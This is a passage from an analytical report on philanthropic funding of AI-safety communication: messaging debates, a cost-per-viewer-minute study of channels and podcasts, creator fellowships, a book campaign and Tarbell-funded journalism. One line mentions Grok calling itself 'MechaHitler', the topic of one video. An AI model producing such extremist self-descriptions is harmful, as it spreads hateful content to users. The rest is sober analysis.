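He also thinks that philanthropic money can damage existing support. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht thinks they did so because they believed the opposition to it was genuine. If funders had been building a movement beforehand, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed the opposition as bought. He advises funders to distance themselves very clearly from movement-building.

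Campaigners accept some of this. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that the polarisation of climate change in America was an outcome to avoid "at all costs", and he favours bipartisan messaging to prevent it. Rogers pointed to Insulate Britain, whose road-blocking protesters were unpopular but made home insulation a much more prominent issue. More moderate groups then won policy changes. Leicht replies to such examples that radicals help moderates only when people can tell them apart, which is difficult when they share funders. His reply is strong here because one philanthropy has supplied most of the known money for public communication about AI safety.

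Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* takes the opposite view, that a broader base may be the only way for the field to get what it wants. The coalition behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration includes unions and conservative Christian groups, which suggests that a broad base needn't belong to one party. But its members brought their own priorities, roughly as Leicht predicted. His objection is a strong argument against paying for rallies, but a much weaker one against paying for explainers or reporting. He also favours narrow groups with a real constituency, such as artists who care about copyright.

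### Few people can do the work well

BlueDot says an ideal grantee makes engaging content and understands AI safety well enough to get the details right. It would rather teach the subject to good writers and filmmakers than teach researchers to film. But safety organisations are reluctant to hire creators who are new to the field, because they might mishandle the material and would take time to vet and manage. As a result, much of their work never reaches the public. According to the interviews with existential risk organisations, the shortage also arises because many groups recruit mainly within effective altruism.

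Low funding partly causes the shortage. BlueDot also notes that there is no clear way to make a living from AI safety content, and a talented editor with rent to pay won't specialise in a subject whose grants last a few months. More money would ease the shortage, but not quickly.

Funders are short of people as well. An Open Philanthropy employee, writing in a personal capacity, said that the organisation was keen on communication and advocacy but had taken a while to hire staff who knew enough about the opportunities to start funding them. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving was advertising for a programme officer to build "strategic communications capacity" in AI governance. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from 2026, names staff time as the main limit on its impact. The shortage probably disadvantages creators in particular. A $40,000 grant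 to a YouTuber is a hundredth the size of a $4 million grant to a research group but takes more than a hundredth of the time to investigate, so a busy grantmaker has a reason to look at the research group first.

### Legal and reputational risk

American tax law penalises private foundations that spend money on lobbying, which includes ads that ask the public to contact legislators about a particular bill. Funding a film that explains the risks of AI without such a request is generally safe. The law therefore discourages foundations from funding efforts to turn public concern into pressure on officials much more than from funding education.

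Reputation is a wider worry, and Dustin Moskovitz has been unusually open about it. In 2024, while explaining on a forum why he was narrowing the range of work he funded, he listed burdens other than money. One was "anxiety about potential retribution from our national political work", which he was willing to bear because he believed in the work. He was less willing to be responsible for other people's choices, and no longer wanted to see "somebody I personally loathe getting platformed" and then discover that he had funded it. He was discussing all his giving, not AI communication in particular. But podcasts, creator fellowships and newsrooms are a problem for a donor who feels this way, because they exist to give people a platform.

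Habryka, who now runs Lightcone Infrastructure and is a severe critic of Open Philanthropy, thinks these concerns had a large effect. In the podcast episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, he claims that from about 2023 or early 2024 a project had to be obviously free of reputational risk to get funding, because staff had too little contact with Moskovitz to argue for exceptions. Open Philanthropy declined to take part but sent a written response. Listeners pointed out that Moskovitz had rejected "PR risk" as too narrow a description. He had said that energy, attention, stress and political influence were more limited than capital.

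Moskovitz's own solution was to have more donors share the responsibility as well as the cost. Anthropic's employees could become such donors with their new money. More varied funders would also make it easier to learn from rejections. Moskovitz has said he explains fewer of his decisions because critics use the explanations against him, so outsiders often can't tell whether a project was rejected on its merits.

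### Careful messages and blunt ones

The funders' standards have produced a backlash. One forum commenter counted nine emails about AI safety in a single week, averaging 2,699 words, and said 99% of people would never read such things. The commenter thought the field had wasted the publication of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* because AI safety people qualified the warning instead of repeating it, which taught the public that the subject was complicated and probably less worrying than it had sounded. The commenter wanted campaigners to frighten people first, exaggerating if necessary, and add the nuance once politicians were seriously discussing a pause.

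*AI safety needs a different kind of movement* likewise argues for shifting the range of politically acceptable options towards safety until a pause is at least plausible, even if another policy turns out to be better.

The problem with the two-stage plan is that the second message may not get through. Leicht argues that people who join a movement commit themselves to its demands and often see a change of course as betrayal. Karnofsky imagines a public that relaxes as soon as the visible incidents stop, which is another example of people receiving the first message but not the second. And exaggeration gives opponents a valid criticism. But careful messages that nobody hears also leave the public with the wrong idea, and defenders of caution seldom take that into account.

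Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI argues for being blunt without exaggerating. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026), he writes that most people and most policymakers have never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction, so the first job is to tell them. He says most policy organisations instead act as if their audience had heard the case and needed delicate persuasion, and so become preoccupied with respectability. Experts had warned ControlAI that its topics were too extreme for politicians, but it raised them anyway, and 112 British lawmakers have backed its campaign.

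This is good evidence that the experts were too cautious about politicians. It's weaker evidence about the public, because lawmakers in a briefing can ask questions for half an hour, unlike people watching an ad. In the Seismic Foundation's message tests, existential risk was the least effective theme with the public.

Some of the dispute comes from disagreement about the risk itself. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is literally true, so they consider the blunt message accurate. Someone who puts the risk at 10% can't honestly repeat it without a qualification. People in the field could therefore fail to agree on a slogan even if they agreed on everything about audiences and media.

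### A Climate Outreach for AI safety

*Messages, frames and messengers*, by a communications professional with more than ten years' experience in climate work, suggests replacing some of this argument with data, gathered by an AI counterpart to the British charity Climate Outreach. For its project Britain Talks Climate, Climate Outreach surveyed 10,385 people and divided the public into seven groups by their core values. It studied what motivates each group and whom they trust, then gave away the results as a toolkit, with training. Users range from local councils to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

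The AI version would divide the public by values in the same way, map the messengers each group trusts, and test different framings. It would then train doctors, scientists, religious leaders and other trusted people to talk about AI to adults who haven't gone looking for information. The author found no organisation that does all of this. To save money, a pilot could ask the seven existing British groups about AI and use Public Voices in AI, a survey of 3,513 UK residents, for the rest. The author hadn't yet asked the survey's team whether it would cooperate. The author expected opinion to shift by between a few percentage points and the low double digits.

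Hazell has proposed something similar, a consultancy that would commission research on messages and messengers and help safety organisations with interviews and op-eds. One commenter doubted there would be enough demand, since many technical groups want to reach other researchers, not the public. A small project called Safe to Say already does part of this work. According to its *Who builds this*, the project sifts thousands of candidate messages using published evidence and simulated audiences, and a person can overrule the result. Simulated audiences are cheap, but someone still has to check them against real audiences.

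The economic case for a shared body is good. Once anyone has paid for a message test, every organisation can use the result, so each has an incentive to wait for another to pay. BlueDot's interviews suggest that groups that do pay often don't share what they learn. Philanthropic funding can address this sort of problem.

The harder problem is neutrality. Climate groups disagree about a lot, but they agree that emissions should fall. In AI, the proposal found that people who work on present harms barely talk to people who work on existential risk. Suppose the tests show that warnings about lost jobs work better than warnings about extinction, as the proposal predicts for present-day harms in most of the seven groups. Some organisations would change their message, but others would say that extinction is the reason they exist, and the tests could not show which message is more important.

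### What low spending does and doesn't prove

Low spending is some evidence that good opportunities remain, because funders normally take the best ones first and a small amount of money won't have covered many of them. But spending would also be low if funders had looked and found few opportunities worth paying for. The Long-Term Future Fund's disappointing advocacy grants fit this second explanation, though there were too few of them to be conclusive. Coefficient Giving's shortage of staff fits a third explanation, that funders haven't looked very hard.

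Neglectedness is only one of the three factors in the audience comparison, and the framework usually multiplies them. If changes in public opinion had no effect on policy, spending on the public would achieve nothing through policy, however neglected it was. A funder therefore can't infer from a 1% share alone whether the right share is 1%, 5% or 20%.

The figure also counts only philanthropy. Newspaper and television journalists, filmmakers, politicians and AI companies talk to the public about AI without needing grants, and they have talked about its dangers a great deal since September 2026. So even if AI safety donors neglect public communication, the public may still hear about AI risk every day. In that case, a grant is most useful where it pays for something the existing coverage lacks, such as a clear explanation of why safety tests can mislead, or reaches people who don't follow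 the news.

Past successes don't show how much the next grant is worth either. Miles was the first skilled person in the field to make videos full-time, and giving him $60,000 in 2020 may have been an excellent use of money. The fiftieth creator to apply in 2026 will have less to add, and the same $60,000 could pay for research or for briefing officials. Even the Open Philanthropy employee who welcomed more communication doubted that the people doing policy research in Europe should have spent their time on communication instead. To justify the next grant, a funder needs to estimate what this creator would add for this audience and what the money would do elsewhere.

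## Video, podcasts and books, and what a dollar of attention costs

In September 2025, Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch published estimates of this kind for about ten video channels and podcasts. Abramovitch, who makes grants through Manifund, did most of the analysis. They followed the example of GiveWell, which rates global health charities and publishes its spreadsheets so that donors can change the assumptions. Health economists can compare very different charities using a common unit, the year of healthy life. AI safety has no equivalent, so Chen and Abramovitch proposed one for communication. They started with YouTube because its numbers were the easiest to get.

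### The formula

Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute, a minute of watching weighted by who watches, how well the content conveys its message and how far the funder agrees with it. A channel's score is the number of these minutes per dollar:

(views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment) ÷ cost

Multiplying the first three terms gives plain viewer-minutes. Abramovitch wrote a script to collect views and video lengths from YouTube, and he asked creators for their actual watch time. For those who didn't send it, he assumed viewers watch 33% of a video on average. The cost includes the creator's own time, valued at a market salary even if unpaid. Any income from ads and sponsors is subtracted.

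The other three terms are judgements:

- **Audience** is 1 for a person picked at random from the world's population. It rises for people with more influence or money, or at a turning point in their careers, and usually falls between 1 and 10. Abramovitch suggests that an audience consisting only of the American president might deserve a billion.
- **Fidelity** is about how important the message is and how well it gets across, relative to the average Rob Miles video, which scores 1. If you would swap four minutes of some other video for one minute of Miles, that video scores 0.25.
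- **Alignment** runs from −1 to 1. A funder who most wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety, and values a call for a pause half as much, would give a video calling for a pause 0.5. A video urging everyone to build AI as fast as possible might get −1.

### Rob Miles's channel as an example

Miles hadn't replied when the study came out, so his figures were estimates. The script estimated that people had watched his channel for 31.6 million minutes. His known grants totaled about $300,000 but covered only three of the roughly ten years he had been making videos, so Abramovitch assumed a cost of $100,000 a year, or $1 million in all. That makes 31.6 viewer-minutes per dollar.

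Miles's fidelity is 1 by definition. If his alignment is also 1, the audience weight is the only adjustment left. Abramovitch set it at 12, which gives Miles 379 adjusted minutes per dollar. That is above the study's headline range of 150 to 300 for good AI safety channels. With the weight of 4 that Abramovitch gave Rational Animations, Miles would get 126, which is below the range.

The 12 came from an informal survey. Abramovitch asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, and all of them thought of Miles first. Three said they worked in the field because of his videos. But Abramovitch found most of these people at a San Francisco workspace and a social event where people interested in AI safety gather. Their answers are good evidence that Miles has reached many people in the field, but they provide little evidence of what share of his millions of viewers are like them, which is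 what the weight is supposed to reflect.

Miles then gave his channel's actual watch time, 46.4 million minutes, in the comments on *Early work on “GiveWell for AI Safety”*, the Effective Altruism Forum version of the study. He added that his grants totaled only about $300,000, according to an AI research tool. The study had also left out his appearances on Computerphile, a computer science channel, which he estimated at another 97.3 million minutes. He concluded that the study had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8, depending on whether his earliest videos counted.

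| Assumptions about Miles | Viewer-minutes | Cost | Minutes per dollar | With audience weight 4 | With audience weight 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The study's estimates | 31.6 million | $1 million | 31.6 | 126 | 379 |
| Real watch time | 46.4 million | $1 million | 46.4 | 186 | 557 |
| Real watch time, grants only | 46.4 million | $300,000 | 155 | 619 | 1,856 |
| The same, plus Computerphile | 143.7 million | $300,000 | 479 | 1,916 | 5,747 |

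The highest adjusted figure is about 45 times the lowest. The second row is probably the fairest. Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include the years when Miles worked without a grant, and the study treated other creators the same way. Computerphile had its own audience and production costs, which don't appear in the table.

### The comparison with advertising

Chen and Abramovitch compared their results with three ways of buying attention directly. Promoting a YouTube video costs about 3 cents per 15-second view, or about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar. A 30-second advertisement at the 2025 Super Bowl cost $8 million and reached 120 million Americans, which is also about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar. Paying people the average global income to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar.

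A good channel delivers 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar, about 6 to 12 times as many as a Super Bowl advertisement. The advertisement delivers 8 minutes per dollar before weighting, and Abramovitch would give its mostly American audience a weight of about 3, which raises the figure to 24. Comparing the channel's adjusted minutes with the unweighted 8 would exaggerate its advantage to 20 to 40 times. With no weights on either side, Rob Miles's channel beats the advertisement by a factor of four on the study's estimates and six on his real watch time. These ratios are still large, and they would be larger if the benchmarks included the cost of making the advertisement. However, an advertiser can buy 120 million viewers for next February, which is too soon for funders to develop another creator like Miles.

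A dollar spent on newspapers and magazines may buy about as much attention as one spent on YouTube. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to inform the public mainly through traditional media, reported 254 unweighted minutes per dollar, assuming that readers spend 57 seconds on a short article and 123 on a long one. The founder warned that the readership figures were based mostly on circulation and were probably too high.

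The study's best performers included two that earn money: Drew Spartz's Species and The Cognitive Revolution, an interview podcast. The podcast cost an estimated $750,000 over two years and took in $500,000, so the formula counts only $250,000 as its cost. If it had broken even, its cost would have been zero and its score infinite. Yet a donation to a podcast that already pays for itself might not produce any extra minutes. Abramovitch conceded that The Cognitive Revolution "somewhat breaks" his formulas, and that he had measured average cost-effectiveness, while a funder needs to know the effect of the next dollar. The study also covers only channels that lasted long enough to get noticed. A funder choosing among new creators will back some who give up after six videos, and the average should include their costs.

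### Wrong data and bought views

Michaël Trazzi, who hosts the podcast The Inside View and posts clips on TikTok, had the most detailed complaints. The study estimated 18 minutes per dollar for his TikTok account. He said that it had undercounted his viewing by a factor of ten and that he had spent $8,000 of grant money, not $24,000. With both corrections, he calculated 389 minutes per dollar.

Abramovitch stood by the cost and raised it to $26,000. Trazzi had been posting for 13 weeks, most of them unpaid, and if unpaid work counted as free, any creator could look efficient by not drawing a salary. That seems right. But Trazzi was right about the viewing, and dividing his updated watch time by Abramovitch's cost gives 160 minutes per dollar before adjusting for quality. They still disagreed about that adjustment. Abramovitch gave the clips a combined weight of 0.1, because people half-watch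 TikTok as they scroll and most of the clips came from other people's interviews. Trazzi pointed out that most of the viewing came from clips several minutes long, and arrived at 1.0. The account therefore produces 16 adjusted minutes per dollar with Abramovitch's weight, or 160 with Trazzi's.

Trazzi also doubted the study's assumption that podcast listeners get through 33% of an episode. Viewers got through 12% of his own most-viewed podcasts, so the study may have overstated the minutes people spent on other podcasts by a factor of nearly three. The assumption fits polished videos better. The first two long videos from 80,000 Hours's channel, AI in Context, averaged 29% and 35%. The study also gave the Future of Life Institute's podcast 17 million views, but that was the total for the institute's whole YouTube channel, and about 12 million of those views went to three videos about autonomous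 weapons and nuclear war. Trazzi estimated that the podcast itself had around 1 million views. Abramovitch agreed that this estimate was very uncertain.

Trazzi said that some podcasts on the list had advertised heavily to get views, and that this was evident from their likes, since 50 likes on 20,000 views is 20 to 40 times fewer than normal. Abramovitch did not object to advertising, since the cost includes the money spent on it. Chen thought perhaps more creators should try it, although he accepted that people who see a video through paid promotion are less engaged by default.

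That answer works only if the watch time is real. Suppose a podcast buys views of an hour-long episode at 3 cents each, and each viewer leaves after 15 seconds. A dollar then buys 33 views and about 8 minutes of watch time. An analyst who doesn't have the real watch time and assumes that everyone watched a third of the episode would record 667 minutes. Any podcast that advertised and didn't send Abramovitch its data could have gained from this error.

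### Minutes and what they are worth

Even with perfect data on minutes watched, minutes might not be the right thing to count. One commenter imagined 100 million people watching a two-minute introduction and 4 million watching an hour-long one. The long video scores higher under the formula, with 240 million minutes against 200 million. The commenter preferred the short one, because a good explainer says the most important things first. Abramovitch wasn't sure about 4 million but was fairly sure he would prefer the long video if it had 5 or 6 million viewers. That audience would watch 300 to 360 million minutes, so he too seems to think that a minute of the short video might be worth somewhat more.

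Spartz argued the opposite, based on what advertisers pay. A thousand views of a long YouTube video earn roughly $3 to $10 from ads, and short videos earn 10 to 100 times less per view. Advertisers pay for influence over viewers, and Spartz decided against making shorts because their creators "famously" have little of it. Ad rates are decent evidence about which viewers buy things, but not necessarily about which viewers change their minds about AI.

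Michael Dickens, who thought the hundredth minute matters far less than the first, ranked the channels again by views per dollar. Trazzi's TikTok account came first with 217, compared with 36 for AI in Context and 35 for Species. When Dickens combined views and minutes using a geometric mean, AI in Context and Species came first and second, and TikTok dropped to fifth. Rational Animations was ninth out of ten in both rankings. The choice of unit therefore makes a large difference to how TikTok compares, but matters much less for the channels that did well or badly on both.

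Rational Animations ranked low because it is expensive. Abramovitch said it had spent more than everyone else on the list combined. Trazzi thought its audience deserved a higher weight and called its production the best on the list, tied with AI in Context. But Rational Animations ranked eighth even before Abramovitch applied any weights.

Another commenter compared viewer-minutes to the number of bednets a malaria charity hands out, as opposed to the number of malaria cases it prevents. The comparison is a good one, but bednet counts are more informative. Trials have shown roughly how many deaths a thousand bednets avert, so a charity can estimate lives saved from the number of nets. Nobody has a conversion rate for minutes of video. Creators can see on YouTube when viewers left, but not whether they understood anything. Abramovitch called viewer-minutes an imperfect proxy for engagement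 and acknowledged that he really wanted to buy thought, career changes, protests and letters to the government.

### Counting emails instead

A few days later, *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (Trazzi, 2025) proposed counting actions, if those are the goal. It kept the three weights but replaced minutes with the number of views multiplied by the share of viewers who do what the video asks.

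Trazzi's main example was Siliconversations, a small animation channel that wasn't in the original study. In May 2025 it released a video about a ControlAI tool that lets people email their representatives in 17 seconds. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, a rate of at least 2.5%. Rational Animations also made a video with ControlAI, which got 1.4 million views, about 18 times as many. From conversations with both organisations, Trazzi believed that the Rational Animations video had produced many fewer emails. He thought this was because Siliconversations devoted its whole video to asking viewers to send emails, whereas the Rational Animations video was about AI risk in general.

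This is useful to know for anyone who wants emails, but it is flawed as a general measure because a video that doesn't ask viewers for anything scores zero. Most of Miles's explainers would score close to zero, including the ones that led people into AI safety careers years later. Trazzi saw this problem and called the approach possibly "short-sighted". He suggested comparing creators only with others who do the same job, and adding weights for neglected kinds of content and for original work such as Suzy Shepherd's short film *Writing Doom*. Each weight captures something real, but people can disagree about how large it should be.

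An email that takes 17 seconds to send is also easy for a legislator's staff to discount, especially if hundreds arrive with similar wording. Counting emails comes closer to measuring the fourth step in the causal chain, where officials notice public concern, but a funder would still need to find out whether anyone in the legislators' offices noticed the emails.

### AI in Context

80,000 Hours has published unusually detailed accounts of its video work. Its *Retrospective and learnings from AI in Context's first two videos* gives these figures for late 2025.

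| | Video on *AI 2027* | Video on MechaHitler |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost, including staff time | About $160,000 | About $174,000 |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Unweighted minutes per dollar | 525 | 144 |

The second video is about the episode in which Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler. The bottom row is calculated from the others. On the same unweighted measure, a Super Bowl advertisement gets about 8 minutes per dollar. Before the launch, the team expected the first video to get 15,000 to 50,000 views. With 50,000 views and the same viewing habits, it would have produced about 3 minutes per dollar, fewer than the advertisement. Since nobody, including the team, foresaw how many views it would get, a funder should be careful about treating 525 minutes per dollar as typical.

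The team credits the topic, the story, the cinematic look and the presenter, Aric Floyd, along with constant testing of titles and thumbnails. The launch also included a newsletter to 500,000 people, which few creators could match. Hank Green told his followers to watch the MechaHitler video twice so that YouTube would show it to everyone, but the team couldn't see any clear effect on views.

80,000 Hours's lowest estimate is that 300 hours of viewing are worth one hour of reading. At that rate, the two videos cost about $33 and $117 per equivalent hour of reading, which the team says would still be towards the cheap end of the programmes it considers worthwhile.

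Critics of the first video were more worried about fidelity. One reader complained that viewers might not realise how heavily *AI 2027* depends on guesses, and another critic thought the video told a story without making an argument. In early 2026 the channel released a third long video, based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that tried to explain a full argument for worrying about loss of control. For the video, 80,000 Hours interviewed Nate Soares for five hours and also included a member of Congress and a former White House AI adviser, with a range of views on the book. One viewer wondered whether it was too technical for a general audience and whether anyone had tested it on one. By then the first video had passed 10 million views and the second 3 million. The team had also hired its director full-time and built a new page telling viewers what to do next, because it thought the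 earlier videos had handled this poorly.

### Fellowships and grants for new creators

An early use of the study was in a pitch to potential supporters of a creator fellowship at Mox, the San Francisco workspace where Abramovitch had done much of his survey. The pitch said that a dollar spent on AI safety video buys about 120 viewer-minutes, called this "attention arbitrage", and proposed to train twenty people for three months. But the 120 was an average for existing channels, most of which had years of practice, and the fellowship was for emerging creators.

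The Frame Fellowship, which Chen co-founded, started smaller, with 11 creators chosen from more than 150 applicants. It brought them to San Francisco from January to March 2026, covered their flights, housing, meals and production, and gave them a stipend. Miles and the AI in Context team were among the mentors. The creators made 260 pieces, which averaged about 27,000 estimated views each. Frame's account doesn't include watch time or the programme's cost, so the programme can't be compared with the figure in the pitch.

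Its other results are more encouraging. Mateus De Sousa's average views per video rose from 20,000 to 200,000, and he got a job in content strategy at the Seismic Foundation and a year's funding from the Future of Life Institute. Of all the fellows, 60% found further money or contracts. The named sources are all organisations that already work on AI safety, however, so this shows that the field wants more creators, but not that they can earn a living outside it. Another fellow, Trazzi, organised a protest of more than 200 people outside Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The New York Times and The Atlantic covered the protest, whose effect would be hard to measure in viewer-minutes.

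One lesson Frame drew was to "optimize for inputs, not outcomes", meaning more videos, more experiments and faster feedback. This is sensible advice for beginners, who learn from early videos that mostly fail, but it is less satisfactory for funders, because judging a programme by its inputs makes it hard to discover that it isn't working. Frame picked 14 members for its second group from hundreds of applicants, who included award-winning filmmakers and former UN staff. It planned to run the group from August to November 2026, and hoped to add two weeks of remote preparation and match each mentor with particular creators.

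The Future of Life Institute's Digital Media Accelerator works more simply, by giving grants to creators, many of them at an early stage. A commenter on the viewer-minute study listed Siliconversations among the channels the institute funds, and said its AI safety videos had around 2 million views. BlueDot thinks the field lacks a fund that would support excellent creators for years rather than months, as funders already do with promising researchers. It would also like to see agencies that handle sponsorship deals, handle contracts and hire editors, because creators spend much of their time keeping their projects going.

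### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Abramovitch estimates that a book takes about 1,000 minutes to read, and he planned to weight reading more heavily than watching video because it requires more effort. Even so, about 84,000 people would have to read a whole book to match the minutes that viewers spent on the first AI in Context video.

Yudkowsky and Soares also wrote with public figures in mind. In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares explained that if public figures started talking about the danger, other people would stop feeling that they had to discuss it quietly. The book became the main work of MIRI's communications team, which prepared its publication, ran the launch and arranged interviews (MIRI, 2025).

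Much of the campaign went into preorders, because they help a book onto the bestseller lists. *Consider preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an appeal to supporters, explained that American orders count most and that bulk orders of more than about 50 copies can count against a book. Before publication, Messinger passed on an estimate in *ChanaMessinger's Shortform* that the book had about 5,000 preorders and needed another 20,000 to reach number one. The book came out in September 2025 and reached number seven on The New York Times's combined print and e-book nonfiction list and number eight in hardcover.

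A bestseller rank shows how a book did against its competitors in a given week, but it is little guide to how many people bought it. One LessWrong user couldn't reconcile the ranking with the small number of Amazon reviews. Another replied that bookshops use the list to decide what to stock, so a place on it can lead to sales as well as reflect them.

The book did well at getting prominent people talking. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, endorsed it. The New York Times had profiled Yudkowsky by release day (MIRI, 2025). *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports praise from Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, whose politics are far apart, and that Representative Brad Sherman held the book up in Congress in January 2026. Some endorsers, such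 as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had already been warning about AI for years, so praise from Bernanke and Goldberg is better evidence that the book reached new people.

Reviewers in AI safety circles disagreed about the book's quality. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found it more accessible than the authors' earlier writing but "significantly less coherent", with examples that don't quite make sense and premises that are never fully explained. Collier also had no idea whether it would convince its intended readers, who haven't read millions of words on the subject. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander recalled asking MIRI, while he was advising on grants, why he should fund MIRI instead of groups with more impressive staff or a more famous spokesperson. MIRI answered "moral clarity", a claim about its message that neither sales nor viewer-minutes can test.

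When MIRI asked for donations at the end of 2025, a potential donor asked which of its projects had succeeded, how it could tell, and what each had cost. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, replied that the book felt like "a slam dunk", but gave no figures for it. He said that MIRI doesn't publish exhaustive budgets and seeks donors who will fund a series of long shots in the hope of an occasional big success, and that donors who want to buy a known product should give it less money. The book may well have been one of those successes, but an employee's impression is weak evidence, and without knowing what the book campaign cost, a donor can't tell whether the same money would have achieved more if spent on videos.

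## Paying for journalism about AI

Donors who fund journalism shouldn't know in advance what its message will be, as they usually do with a book or an explainer video. Readers have little reason to trust a newspaper that lets donors approve its stories, so funders of reporting promise editorial independence, meaning that the newsroom chooses, reports and publishes stories without their interference. Philanthropists who worry about AI and a company that sells it both fund newsrooms on this promise, and critics of each think it isn't enough.

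Most of the philanthropists' money goes through the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has received about $26 million since 2022, nearly all of it from Coefficient Giving and Jaan Tallinn. Tarbell runs a fellowship, makes grants, gives senior journalists time for long projects and publishes the news site Transformer. It wants Transformer to become the definitive source on advanced AI for "key decision-makers", so part of this money pays for journalism that isn't mainly for the public.

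### A year as a Tarbell fellow

Candidates for the 2027–28 fellowship take a work test and then interview, first with Tarbell and later with newsrooms, according to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*. From June to August, fellows take a full-time remote course on AI and journalism, with graded assignments, and then meet for a week of workshops. They work as reporters in a newsroom from September to May and may stay for another year. CBS News, Time, MIT Technology Review and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism have all hosted fellows.

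The Tarbell Center pays its fellows' salaries. Most fellows get between $75,000 and $120,000, depending on their experience and the cost of living, and senior fellows with at least seven years in the profession get up to $135,000. For the 2024 placements, the Center offered stipends of up to $50,000. The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. At the current rates, salaries for 16 fellows would cost between $1.2 million and $2.2 million a year.

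Once a fellow arrives, the newsroom's own editors are in charge, according to people familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media. They spoke to Tani (2025) for *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* but wouldn't discuss the fellowship on the record. The Verge, Vox Media's technology site, treats its fellows largely like junior employees.

How much reporting a Tarbell fellowship adds depends on the newsroom that hosts the fellow. NBC News took on a fellow in September 2025 and announced major layoffs a month later. A newsroom in that position probably wouldn't have hired another AI reporter with its own money. At an outlet that would have hired one anyway, Tarbell saves the company a salary and adds little coverage.

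### Small grants and the $10 million programme

Tarbell also funds single projects by journalists who aren't fellows. These grants range from $1,000 to $20,000 and can cover any reporting cost, including the journalist's own time (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting*). Freelancers and staff reporters anywhere in the world can apply. Paying for time probably matters most to freelancers, who often earn the same fee for a story no matter how long the reporting takes.

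Tarbell requires a letter of interest from an editor before it pays, according to *Tarbell AI Reporting Grants*, a notice from the Global Forum for Media Development about the 2025 round. This is a useful check because someone outside Tarbell has to want the story. The outlet must also be able to accept grant money for stories, which excludes newspapers that refuse it on principle.

In October 2026 Tarbell began to fund whole teams, series and new outlets. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) reports that Tarbell aims to award at least $10 million by the end of 2027 and that newsrooms can apply to the current round until 11 December. Most of these grants will be between $50,000 and $500,000, but a few could be worth millions, according to *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Over the previous four years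 Tarbell had committed about $400,000 in grants, a figure that can't include the fellows' salaries.

The first grant, $480,000 for the show *Machine Gods*, is larger than all of those earlier grants combined. Another $250,000 goes to NPR, the American public radio network, for a desk covering how AI relates to politics, money and power. Together the two grants are 7% of the $10 million.

*Machine Gods* is a video podcast that NPR distributes twice a week. Its hosts are Kevin Roose, formerly of The New York Times, and Casey Newton, who founded the technology newsletter Platformer. They used to present the Times's podcast *Hard Fork*. According to Newsroom America's *NPR launching new AI podcast 'Machine Gods'* (2026), they call their approach "AI realism", meaning that they take the technology seriously without assuming that everyone is doomed. They also promise to challenge the hype. Tarbell's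 choice of these hosts suggests that it isn't trying to spread fear of extinction.

It's less clear what the grant adds. NPR (2026) announced the show, which it described as a major acquisition, in mid-September, almost three weeks before Tarbell announced the grant. Two well-known hosts with a national network behind them could probably have found other backers. But the hosts may have known about the grant when they signed with NPR, and a new show may need money before it can sell advertising. NPR's public editor, who examines the network's journalism, wrote about the arrangement in November (McBride, 2026, *'Machine Gods,' NPR's new podcast about AI, is a unique business deal*).

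### Three assessments of Tarbell

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety research organisation Apollo Research, has dealt with several Tarbell reporters as a source. In a review that Manifund republishes, he writes that they are often less experienced than their senior colleagues but ask better questions and write better articles. He says they have read the paper they are asking about, and their articles contain far fewer factual errors than he is used to. He adds that their questions are often critical, and that by "better" he doesn't mean they agree with him.

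Hobbhahn is well placed to notice mistakes about his own research, and a three-month course on AI should prevent such mistakes. But he works in AI safety, and he liked the reporters enough to recommend a $10,000 donation. Someone who suspects Tarbell of choosing sympathetic reporters would learn more from a similar review by a researcher who thinks the risks of AI are exaggerated.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and a guide for donors, did not know in November 2025 whether AI journalism needed more investment or whether people who want to do it need fellowships. There was more technology reporting every day, and he never had trouble finding material. Still, he knew of at least one fellow who had gone on to do good work. He thought Tarbell seemed fairly unique and would have been happy for it to get a lot more money.

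Mowshowitz's doubt has become more persuasive since September 2026, when public attention to AI risk surged and newsrooms gained a commercial reason to cover it. But he reads about AI for a living. Even if he has enough material, someone who reads only The Seattle Times, now one of Tarbell's partners, may not get accurate coverage.

Marcus Abramovitch, who did most of the analysis of AI safety videos, gave Tarbell $7,500 but worried that it wanted to grow extremely quickly and hadn't been very cost-effective, though he hadn't done many calculations. Tarbell once aimed to grow tenfold within five years and to support 1,000 high-quality stories by 2029. If it supported that many stories with only the money it has received so far, each would have cost $26,000, which is more than its largest reporting grant. That would be cheap for a long investigation but very expensive for a daily news item.

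None of the three tried to measure what the reporting did to public opinion or policy.

### OpenAI's complaint to NBC News

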